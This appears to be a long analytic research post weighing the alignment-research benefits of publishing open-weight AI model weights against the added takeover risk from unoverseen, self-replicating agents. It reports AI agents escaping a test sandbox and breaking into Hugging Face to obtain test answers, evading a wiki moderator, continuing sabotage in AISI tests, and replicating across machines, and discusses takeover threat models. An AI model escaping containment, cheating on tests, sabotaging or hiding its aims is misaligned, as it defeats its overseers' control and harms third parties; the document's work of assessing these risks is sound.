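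*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified those on safety and reliability with the help of an OpenAI model. Six American universities produced 795 of these papers and five AI companies produced 383, so the universities accounted for 67% of the combined total. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

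The 67% could be too high or too low as an estimate of the outside share. It may be too high because the category includes work on bias and on how products behave in use, whereas the companies concentrate on alignment and testing. The count also misses research that companies don't publish. An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), found only 80 papers on safe AI development from leading companies between January 2022 and July 2024, and warned that companies may withhold results for commercial reasons. The 67% may be too low because Strauss and colleagues left out every other university, as well as non-profit groups and independent researchers.

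Inside and outside research are also harder to separate than these counts suggest. Half of the papers in the CSET sample had an author at a company, and 35% had authors from both companies and universities. For *r*, researchers count as insiders only if they work for the company that trained the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) has a co-author at Meta, but it counts as outside research because it studies Alibaba's Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers found that activations recorded before harmful fine-tuning could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly afterwards, a result they couldn't have obtained from the text of its answers.

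### The estimate as a chain

These pieces fit together as a chain of shares, each taken from what the one before it leaves:

The quantity *r* is the product of the share of alignment progress made by outsiders, the share of that progress that needs weights, the share of that weight-dependent progress that needs this release, and the effect of extra progress on *P*.

The third share leaves out work that researchers could do just as well on models already public.

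The values here are illustrative. Suppose outsiders make 30% of alignment progress, which is well below their share of papers because companies' work is cited more and some of it is unpublished. Suppose also that half of the outsiders' progress depends on access to weights, and that 10% of that half depends on this release. The release then adds 30% × 50% × 10% = 1.5% to alignment progress. If each 1% of extra progress removes 0.1% of *P*, then *r* = 1.5 × 0.1% = 0.15%. With *P* at 10%, research on the released model would lower the probability of takeover by 0.015 percentage points.

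Someone with different but defensible views could get a very different answer.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment progress made by outsiders | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of that which needs weights | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of that which needs this release | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Extra progress from the release | 0.09% | 1.5% | 14.4% |
| Part of *P* removed by each 1% of extra progress | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
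| ***r*** | **0.0009%** | **0.15%** | **7.2%** |

The highest value of *r* is 8,000 times the lowest. Few people would choose all the low values or all the high ones, so the table exaggerates the spread, but it does show which estimates are most uncertain. The effect on *P* contributes a factor of 50, the share that needs this release contributes 15, and the shares for outsiders and for weights together contribute about 11.

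The effect on *P* is the least known, and counting papers can't help us estimate it. For a finding to make takeover less likely, it has to be correct, the companies building the most dangerous systems have to use it, and it has to prevent a failure they wouldn't have prevented anyway. Stopping fine-tuning early, for example, helps only if the people doing the fine-tuning know about it and accept a slightly less capable model. Extra research is also worth most when alignment is moderately difficult. If present methods are nearly good enough, there is little risk left to remove, and if the problem is far beyond anyone, 1.5% more progress won't solve it.

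One way to choose a value is to estimate how much *P* would fall if the world did twice as much alignment research, which is easier to have an opinion about. The middle column implies about 10%, if the effect is proportional. Someone who thinks that doubling would halve the risk would use 0.5% instead of 0.1%, which gives *r* = 0.75%. Someone who thinks it would remove only 1% of the risk would use 0.01%, which gives 0.015%. These estimates are still guesses, but people can compare them. Returns to research probably aren't proportional, and the first few per cent may be worth more than the average.

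The 50% share for work that needs weights applies if the developer would otherwise offer the model as a hosted service. If the developer would otherwise keep the model secret, the share becomes 100% and *r* doubles to 0.3%. If the developer would otherwise give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them, the share falls below 50%.

### Whether findings on weaker models carry over

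Open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and the open models that researchers can afford to run are often the smaller ones. Most of the models in the CSET study have between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The largest model on which Drake and Eberstadt could run both training methods had 32 billion. If takeover comes from much more capable systems, results from these models might not apply to them.

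Research on emergent misalignment gives this worry some support. Of the 12 open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and these were the only two instruction-trained models above 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in one run. A researcher with access only to smaller models might have concluded that training on insecure code rarely causes lasting misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), another group's study of open models, found misalignment rates well under 1%.

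But the case against small models is weaker than it looks. They readily become misaligned when the training examples are openly harmful, such as Drake and Eberstadt's medical advice. Wang and colleagues explained misalignment in GPT-4o by a persona that training strengthens, and the same mechanism turned up in the much smaller Qwen models, though the numerical results carried over less well.

If results from weak models don't apply to strong ones, the models already public are a poor substitute for a stronger new release, so a larger share of research needs that release. But research on the new model also reduces *P* by less if that model is well behind the systems that might take over. Poor transfer therefore raises the estimated benefit of a release near the frontier and lowers it for one far behind.

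### Diminishing returns

Casper writes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that it is hard to overstate the benefits of the safety research that open models allow. He also writes that a powerful new open model now appears every few weeks. Even if he is right about the benefits, such frequent releases lower *r* for any single one.

Each new release could make fewer additional research projects possible than the last. Suppose each release of similar ability supports 10% of the projects that no earlier model could support. The first release then makes 10% of all the projects possible. The second adds 10% of the remaining 90%, or 9%, and the tenth adds 10% × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. Even 4% is probably too high, because the number of researchers is limited and a project on the newest model often replaces one on an older model.

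A release makes more alignment research possible if it offers something new. DeepSeek's R1, which was near the frontier when it came out, probably did more for alignment than a later model of similar ability would have. Variety also has some value, since Schreiber and Goldstein could see the effect of size only because they had 12 models to compare. A model of a size or type that researchers already have is worth much less to them. The developer can ask alignment researchers what they would do with the weights and which public model they would use otherwise. If most of them name a public model, 10% is too high.

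## Checking whether researchers could get the same access another way

The middle estimate of *r*, 0.15%, assumes that a developer that keeps its weights would sell ordinary access to the model and offer researchers nothing more. Some companies do offer more. Any alignment work that researchers could do with this extra access would happen without the release, so its contribution must be subtracted from *r*. Giving vetted researchers deep access to a model without publishing its weights is called structured access.

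### Access through a company's service

Researchers can do a good deal of research on model behaviour through ordinary paid access, which is cheap. Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, it charged $4.40 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At that price, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $440.

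Access to a model's answers may not be enough, though. Tse and colleagues point out that models increasingly reason at length before they answer, and the answer doesn't fully reveal that reasoning, so a model could form a harmful plan while its answers look obedient. A researcher who sees only the answers can't check for this.

The 50% share for work that needs weights already excludes work an ordinary customer can do, so that work should not be subtracted from *r* again.

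Fine-tuning through a service gives researchers even more access, and it was enough for Betley and colleagues to discover emergent misalignment. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a provider can detect and cut off a customer who uses fine-tuning to strip out safety training. They count this as an advantage, and it is one against criminals. But a researcher who trains a model to misbehave, to study how misbehaviour arises, uploads much the same data as a criminal would. A provider that blocks all such data also blocks the research, unless it knows who the researcher is and makes an exception. The OpenAI terms described earlier date from June 2025 and may have changed.

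Some companies give selected outsiders versions with fewer refusals. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* describes Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 that lacks its cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Government testers get similar access. When the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July, they compared it with closed models that had their safeguards switched off. The strongest of these ran code of their choosing on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks in the browser-exploit benchmark, and Kimi K3 did so on none.

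This access lets researchers make measurements that an ordinary customer couldn't. But it is designed for security work, and a model without cybersecurity safeguards may still refuse requests on other subjects. To repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and refusal-free models, an outsider would need a version that refuses nothing and permission to fine-tune it.

### Access to the model itself

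A company could also let researchers study a model's activations remotely. The researcher would write a short program specifying which layers' activations to record, or what pattern to add to them. The company would run it alongside the model and send back the results. This would support much of the interpretability work described earlier, including steering. It wouldn't let researchers compare training methods or save copies of the model during training, and the company would see every experiment.

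Large experiments would also have to run on the company's machines because activations take up so much space. If a layer produces 6,000 two-byte numbers per token, its activations over a billion tokens fill 12 terabytes. Companies also have a reason to limit access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers can use an API to steal information about the model behind it. Some APIs return the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, but these reveal much less than activations do.

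Controlled download gives approved people the weights themselves. Researchers would register, prove who they are and accept conditions on use. They could then do almost everything a public release allows, although others would need approval to repeat their experiments. But if a single approved user passes the file on, the release becomes public, and the developer can't undo it.

Toh and Jain would allow such downloads only for models below the frontier, and they place safety and alignment research in that tier. For the strongest models, they rule out public downloads and propose hosted access or formal agreements for vetted organisations, plus structured access for auditors and for people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. An interpretability researcher would have to qualify for one of these routes to work on a frontier model. The scheme is a proposal to regulators and national AI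 safety institutes, so it doesn't yet give anyone access.

Downloadable weights help only people who can run the model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it, so GLM-5.3 would need roughly 900 gigabytes, or seven of Nvidia's H200 chips. Those would have cost about $224,000 at early-2025 prices, not including servers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German site about AI, gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, so it must refer to a heavily compressed copy, and what researchers find inside such a copy may not hold for the original. Researchers can rent chips instead, but the cost still shuts some people out. If a company ran the model on its own hardware and gave outsiders access to its activations, it could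 serve researchers who can't afford to run a downloaded copy.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company on its own systems. In principle, they could study a model in more depth than anyone who has only its published weights, because they could see the training data, copies saved during training and models the company never releases. Wang and colleagues needed some of that data for their study of GPT-4o. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before a release, and say that audits of open-weight models must include the weights and internal states.

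But evaluators mainly judge whether a particular model is safe, which leaves them less time to develop new methods. A company can also host only a few evaluators, and it controls their contracts. A promise to admit evaluators should therefore reduce *r* only to the extent that the company has said what they may see and publish.

Delayed release gives researchers everything that immediate release would, only later. Casper and colleagues recommend starting with partial access, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Research loses little if the delay is short. If a model would give researchers something new for six months before an equivalent one came out, a two-week delay would use up about 8% of that time and lower *r* from 0.15% to about 0.14%. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025, citing safety. GLM-5.3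 is the clearest recent case of delayed release.

### How Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model was better at hacking than the company had planned. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the browser-exploit benchmark ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

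Paying customers got access next, through Z.ai's API and its coding subscriptions, though the company said it would keep the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It published the weights on 28 August. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. Hugging Face's record, *GLM-5.3* (2026), shows that Z.ai didn't limit downloads to approved users, though it could have, and that the model has been downloaded more than 442,000 times.

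The order gave Z.ai two weeks in which it could still change its mind, and gave its partners a chance to find problems first. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so he isn't an independent observer, but the precedent may matter to other developers.

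It is hard to tell what else the delay achieved, because Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists many benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation. Outsiders can't see what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model in response. The company had described three kinds of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. That training and the limit on sensitive cyber functions became much less effective on 28 August because, by its own account, Z.ai can't control how people modify or use the published model.

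The early stages did little for alignment research, because Z.ai chose its partners for their security expertise and two weeks is too short for most research projects. Nearly all the research benefit could come only after the weights were released.

That benefit could be real. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, and every improvement came from later training. Both models' weights are public, so researchers can compare them and look for what changed inside when the hacking ability grew faster than the developer expected. No hosted service would allow that. But GLM-5.3 only tied with Kimi K3 on a general index of ability, so researchers who just wanted a strong open model already had one. Few people seem to have trained GLM-5.3 further so far. Its model card lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, though researchers don't have to upload theirs.

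### Whether better access would make release unnecessary

Someone who accepts that outside research lowers the risk of takeover can still oppose publishing weights. If a company gave safety researchers access to activations, refusal-free versions and fine-tuning, they could do most of the work that now depends on open models, and the company could still monitor the model and withdraw it. Tse and colleagues concede that staged release, access for vetted researchers and controlled downloads keep many of the benefits of openness without the full risk. Some of them work at Z.ai, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate how well the restricted options work.

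Supporters of open weights reply that a company choosing whom to let in may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it, and can't know in advance which outsider will find something important. Drake and Eberstadt didn't fully expect to end up warning about a popular remedy, so they would have had to promise something else in an application for access. Toh and Jain suggest that national institutes could choose the researchers instead. This would stop a company from picking its own critics but would still leave out people who don't look promising on paper.

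A developer can also withdraw access halfway through a project, or insist on approving results before publication. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, which makes release dangerous but also protects researchers from both restrictions.

The most practical objection is that nobody has offered alignment researchers enough structured access to replace open weights in anything like the 258 papers that Miller and colleagues found. The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that vet organisations for hacking ability serve a different purpose. A company could fix the shortage by spending more on staff and computing, but the problems of selection, withdrawal and control over publication would also need either contracts that bind the company or someone independent to run the scheme.

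### Adjusting the estimate

Suppose other forms of access could serve 80% of the weight-dependent work that the release would make possible. Only 20% of that work then depends on release, so the estimate of extra alignment progress falls from 1.5% to 30% × 50% × 20% × 10% = 0.3%. If each 1% of progress still removes 0.1% of *P*, *r* falls from 0.15% to 0.03%. With *P* at 10%, research on the released model would lower the probability of takeover by 0.003 percentage points instead of 0.015.

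The 80% has to be a share of the work that needs this release. A scheme might cover 80% of weight-dependent research in general but only 40% of the projects that need the new model, perhaps because those projects involve training it in unusual ways. *r* would then fall only to 0.09%.

Another easy mistake is to use the 80% when nobody has offered the access. In mid-August, an opponent of publishing GLM-5.3 could have argued that researchers would learn nearly as much through vetted access. Z.ai was offering such access to security partners, but that didn't help researchers who wanted to study the model's activations. Without the release, they would have had only the ordinary service, so the right figure was still 0.15%, and using 0.03% would have understated the research benefit by a factor of five.

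An arrangement that a company has announced but not yet opened falls in between. If it has a one-in-four chance of opening in time and covering 80% of the work, the expected coverage is 20% and *r* is 0.12%.

A developer judging its own release can create the access itself, which an outside critic can't do. It should then treat a hosted service with structured access as a separate alternative, include the cost of running it, and use the lower *r* only if it is going to set up the service. If it withholds the weights because of that comparison but never sets up the service, it gives up the research as well as the release.

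## Estimating the danger from agents that nobody oversees

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control it would keep under structured access. The resulting danger, *a*, is how much the release raises the probability of takeover through agents that nobody oversees.

A single runaway agent on one computer is unlikely to cause a takeover. The main worry is autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI system's ability to copy itself, obtain money and computing power, and adjust to obstacles without human help. Copies that spread faster than people can find and remove them form an uncontained population. Estimating *a* means estimating the chance that a release leads to such a population and the chance that the population then causes a takeover.

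### How a released model could escape control

A developer may publish a model that is already misaligned. For that to cause harm, training would have to give the model an aim that the pre-release tests missed, and someone would have to run it as an agent for long enough, with enough tools, for it to act on that aim. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a small incident of this kind from a December 2025 study, in which scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

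A company that hosts a misaligned model can search its records for more incidents after finding one. After four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Nobody can run such a search on a downloaded model, because any transcripts stay on the users' machines.

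A model may also behave well at release and become misaligned when a user fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safety training, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can cause emergent misalignment. This produces a misaligned agent only if the user misses the damage and deploys the model as an agent. A company that sells fine-tuning can test each customer's version and monitor it with separate programs. People who fine-tune on their own hardware have to do this themselves, and many won't. Accidents like this are probably the most common way for a released model to go wrong and the least dangerous. A model that misbehaves in a few per cent of its answers might delete files or lie to its user, but it is unlikely to stick to a harmful plan for weeks.

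Someone could set a model loose on purpose. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an agent program called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. It did no serious damage, but it showed that somebody was willing to try. Doing the same with a strong open-weight model takes hardware, some starting money and a downloadable version that doesn't refuse. The model doesn't have to be misaligned, since it may only be following instructions. The provider of a hosted model could refuse the request, notice the activity or close the account.

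Criminals already leave agents to work alone for long periods. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, an attacker's agent, built on a DeepSeek model, spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that the provider hosted. The attacker sent brief messages such as "Go on" and occasionally checked the results. When security software blocked one approach, the agent switched to another without instructions. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the attacker may have used a hosted copy, in which case the host failed to stop the attack.

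Finally, people may draw new abilities out of a model long after its release. They can improve the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and breaks a task into steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with the best model using a minimal scaffold, though the gap has since narrowed. People can also train the model further. In February 2025 researchers published 1,000 worked examples that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. Anyone could then use them to train the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta had published in July 2024, before that method was available. A company that hosts its model can test it again when a new method appears and restrict it if necessary, but it can't restrict copies that people have downloaded.

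These later abilities count towards *a* only if the old model is still among the best that people can download when the new method arrives. Usually a stronger open-weight model will have replaced it, unless governments have stopped new releases. In that case, people who wanted an unsupervised agent would have to improve the models already published.

### Tests of replication

Researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves, mostly under easy conditions. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from AISI, divides the task into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on another machine, and keeping it running there. None of the five advanced models tested could do all of this, but models were improving at parts of it.

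AISI later published new results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. An agent that had to complete four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, would complete all four 13% of the time, and a real agent would also have to avoid detection.

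The tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do to replicate in the real world. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate outside the tests, or that it would try to without instructions. AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts in models released up to October 2025. That is reassuring about models that are misaligned when the developer publishes them, but not about people who deliberately run a model without oversight, because they can tell it to replicate.

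Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole process in May 2026. It told models to break into computers that had planted security flaws, copy a model's weights and the program that runs it onto them, and start a working copy. The Qwen models copied themselves. The GPT and Claude models installed Qwen instead, because their own weights aren't public.

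| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B is more relevant to open-weight releases than the 81%, which drew the most attention. Anthropic can cut off a copy of Claude that is breaking into computers. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and nobody can withdraw it. Min reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that this model spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

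Outside experts told Live Science that real networks would be much harder. Moving a file of more than 100 gigabytes across a monitored network creates traffic that defenders are likely to notice. The experts also expect criminals who use agents to be a bigger problem than agents spreading by themselves.

Suppose each copy makes *n* attempts to create another before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The population grows if *n* × *p* is greater than 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate on targets with planted flaws, four attempts per copy would be enough. If the rate fell to 1% on real targets, each copy would need more than 100 attempts, and every failure would give defenders another chance to find it.

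In October 2026 Anthropic published its own tests of open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat* reports that GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, spread the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 across all eight machines of a simplified network in four of five trials, and reached seven in the other. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the target machines were too small for it. No other open-weight model completed the test without GLM-5.2's help.

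Smaller models have the opposite problem. They fit on cheap devices but can't complete the process. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

This gap may close quickly. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the researchers estimate that a model small enough for cheap devices could replicate by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the same rate. Anthropic has an interest in this warning because it competes with open-weight developers, but it also reported the results that make the threat look less urgent.

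### A forecast for 2026

One way to check how fast the danger is growing is to compare events with a 2025 forecast, *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a company develops the first model able to replicate without human control in early 2026. About six months later, someone publishes a model capable enough to do the same. Some people run it carelessly, and others send it out with money and instructions to spread. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027. In November, 70% of the copies exist to earn money, often for the people who launched them, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% have destructive ones.

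The scenario was roughly right about when an open model would pass a simplified replication test, since Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Judging by public reports, it was wrong about the population. Most incidents reported that autumn were attacks that a person had set up. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that looked for flaws in popular web applications and attacked them with no human in the loop, which Google's analysts said they were seeing for the first time. It used both hosted and local models. A person had built it, though, and the analysts could read that person's notes on an exposed server.

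In *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports the closest match to the scenario, a malicious agent that was looking for exposed AI models to hijack and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Like most of the agents in the scenario, it was meant to make money.

The lack of reports is good evidence that there aren't 100,000 rogue agents, because so many agents renting computers and committing crimes would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against a few hundred that avoid attention.

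The cost of computing power may explain some of the difference. GLM-5.3 needs about seven high-end chips to run. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, a machine with seven chips costs about $184,000 a year. If each machine could serve 50 agents at once, 100,000 agents would need 2,000 machines, which would cost about $368 million a year, or $1 million a day. Agents could steal computing power instead. Help Net Security reports that some attackers ran up more than $100,000 in a day on victims' cloud accounts, and that the worst thefts reached $1 million before someone stopped them. A population of 100,000 agents would need a theft of that size every day. Smaller or more efficient models would reduce the cost, which is one reason to take progress in small models seriously.

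Even in the scenario, the rogue population doesn't take over. Its members can improve themselves only through fine-tuning and better scaffolds, and they remain well behind the models inside the leading companies. The more serious threat comes from Agent-4, a later and much more advanced model. A developer that accepted the whole forecast could therefore consider an uncontained population likely but a takeover by it unlikely.

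### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known escape involved closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could exploit known software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. According to the OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts quoted in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the agents found an unknown flaw in the software separating the test from the internet, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* adds that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one.

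The incident is evidence against assuming that hosted models are safe. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed unusual activity. OpenAI had missed other problems too. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reports that its agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded the moderator's attempts to remove them. An open-weight release should therefore be compared with hosting under oversight that sometimes fails. If a host stops seven out of ten runaway agents, three keep running. Without the host, all ten would, so an escape is about three times as likely to last.

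The incident also shows what a host can still do after its oversight fails. Once OpenAI had connected the agents to the attack, it could stop them, read the records of their actions, and publish an investigation in August that named the models. Hugging Face had been unable to tell whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model. If someone had launched the same attack with an open-weight model on rented machines, no company would have had the records. Investigators would have had to find the machines one by one, and the person responsible could have started again elsewhere.

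Open weights helped the victim, Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 for its analysis. This is a real benefit of releasing GLM-5.2 and its predecessors, and it makes an uncontained population of agents a little easier to fight. It is weaker evidence for releasing another model, because defenders already have GLM-5.2.

Some experts see the attack as a small version of something much worse. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He thinks the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and weren't trying to take over completely. IBTimes UK reports that Amodei warned in September that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could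 take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

If Amodei is right about closed models and open ones stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model could have that ability between July 2027 and April 2028. Both dates are guesses that depend on Amodei's own guess, but a developer planning its next few releases can't ignore them.

### Whether one open model is enough

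Research on keeping control of AI usually assumes an operator who wants to stay in control. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, some people in AI safety objected that open-weight models break this assumption, because people will eventually try every use of them, however reckless. They concluded that one capable open model is enough to create this danger, since anyone who wants to run a dangerous agent can use that model even if all other developers withhold their weights.

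They also argued that nobody has a plan for stopping open releases if models become dangerous. A company that found signs of danger in its own model might keep quiet, and researchers don't agree on which signs should stop further releases. Governments hadn't committed to restricting open models at any particular point, and a restriction would have to cover every country where a developer might publish. Limiting access to a model can also fail, as it did in 2023, when Meta gave a model to approved researchers and someone posted it on a public forum within a week.

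The part about plans still looks mostly right. The EU's code requires its signatories to assess loss of control before a release, and Amodei has called for mandatory testing, but neither measure would help anyone find or stop copies already in circulation. Cloud companies could check who rents large amounts of computing power, which would be the beginning of a plan, but those checks would do little about stolen computers or machines that people own.

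The claim that one model is enough weakens the case against a particular release if a sufficiently capable model is already public, because another release at the same level adds almost nothing to *a*. Nearly all of the danger comes from the first release that makes a self-sustaining population possible. The tests suggest that no open-weight model has reached that point, since GLM-5.2 could spread a small model under easy conditions but couldn't copy itself onto the same machines. The argument is therefore strongest against releasing a model that is clearly better at sustaining such a population than anything people can already download.

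Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is less worried. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and expects the gap to continue. If the closed models are aligned, they would have six months to warn people and prepare a defence, and he thinks defenders would keep the advantage after that. He also points out that people who have an open model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading company could. He and other early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open had feared that anyone with a powerful model would become a rival to the leading laboratories.

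His six months falls within AISI's range of four to seven months for cyber ability. A lead of that length matters a lot when abilities change quickly. In Palisade's tests, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, so a model six months behind might still fail most of the time. Tests of today's closed models also give early warning, because they show roughly what open models will be able to do next year.

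Using the lead for defence is harder. The strongest closed models refused to help Hugging Face, though companies could fix this by approving defenders in advance. Many devices will remain easy targets however capable the closed models are, because their owners never update them. Cybernews mentions Kimwolf, a botnet found in 2025 that had taken over more than 1.8 million Android devices.

Alexander also thinks that an AI system planning a takeover would hide until it was ready to win. If he is right, a population of capable agents might cause little visible trouble while it grew, and defenders would have to look for it without a clear sign that it existed.

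### If the closed models are misaligned too

Alexander's argument depends on closed models being aligned, and he concedes that nobody yet knows how to align AI. AISI tested current Anthropic models in the role of research agents inside an AI company, starting them partway through a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A defender that helps the attacker even 3% of the time could seriously weaken the defence in a long campaign.

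Open-weight agents do the most damage when the closed models aren't trying to take over but can't be relied on to defend against open ones. If the closed models are misaligned enough to take over themselves, open models add little danger, because *a* counts only takeovers that wouldn't have happened without the release, and *P* already includes those that begin inside a company.

The cases can be combined into one estimate of the chance that an uncontained population causes an additional takeover. Suppose there is a 50% chance that closed models are good defenders, which leaves the population a 0.1% chance of causing one. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that they are unreliable, which raises it to 2%, and a 20% chance that they would take over anyway, which makes it roughly zero. The average is

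50% × 0.1% + 30% × 2% + 20% × 0% = 0.65%.

Almost all of this comes from the intermediate case. Someone confident that closed models will defend well should use a figure near 0.1%, and someone convinced that closed models will take over should also use a low figure, for the opposite reason. So pessimism about AI in general doesn't imply a high value of *a*.

### Building the estimate

The estimate has two parts:

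*a* = the chance that the release leads to an uncontained population × the chance that this population causes a takeover that wouldn't otherwise occur.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Release leads to an uncontained population | 1% | 10% |
| The population causes an additional takeover | 0.1% | 1% |
| ***a*** | **0.001%** | **0.1%** |

These values are illustrative. The low case fits a model only slightly better than those already public, released when defenders have strong, reliable closed models. The high case fits a release near the frontier that is clearly better at replication than other open models, at a time when closed models are less dependable. Nobody has observed either event, so the tests can rule out some extreme values but can't distinguish 1% from 10%. The first row could be far below 1% for a weak model, or above 10% for a future model that could reliably copy itself onto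 ordinary computers.

If a takeover would kill 8 billion people, the low case adds 80,000 expected deaths and the high case adds 8 million. Stakes this large make it worth checking whether each part of the estimate includes only the risk that the release adds.

The calculation must subtract the danger from models that people can already download. Suppose that without the release there is an 8% chance of an uncontained population, which would have a 0.5% chance of causing an additional takeover. With the release, these chances rise to 10% and 1%, because a population built on the new model would be more capable. The risk rises from 8% × 0.5% = 0.04% to 10% × 1% = 0.1%, so *a* is 0.06%. Multiplying only the 2-point rise in the chance of a population by 1% would give 0.02%, which is too low because it leaves out the added danger from populations that would have existed anyway.

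If the alternative is a hosted service, the calculation must also subtract the risk from agents that the host would have failed to stop. If those agents had a 1% chance of leading to an uncontained population, the 10% in the high case becomes 9%, and *a* becomes 0.09%. The correction is larger when the host is worse at stopping agents.

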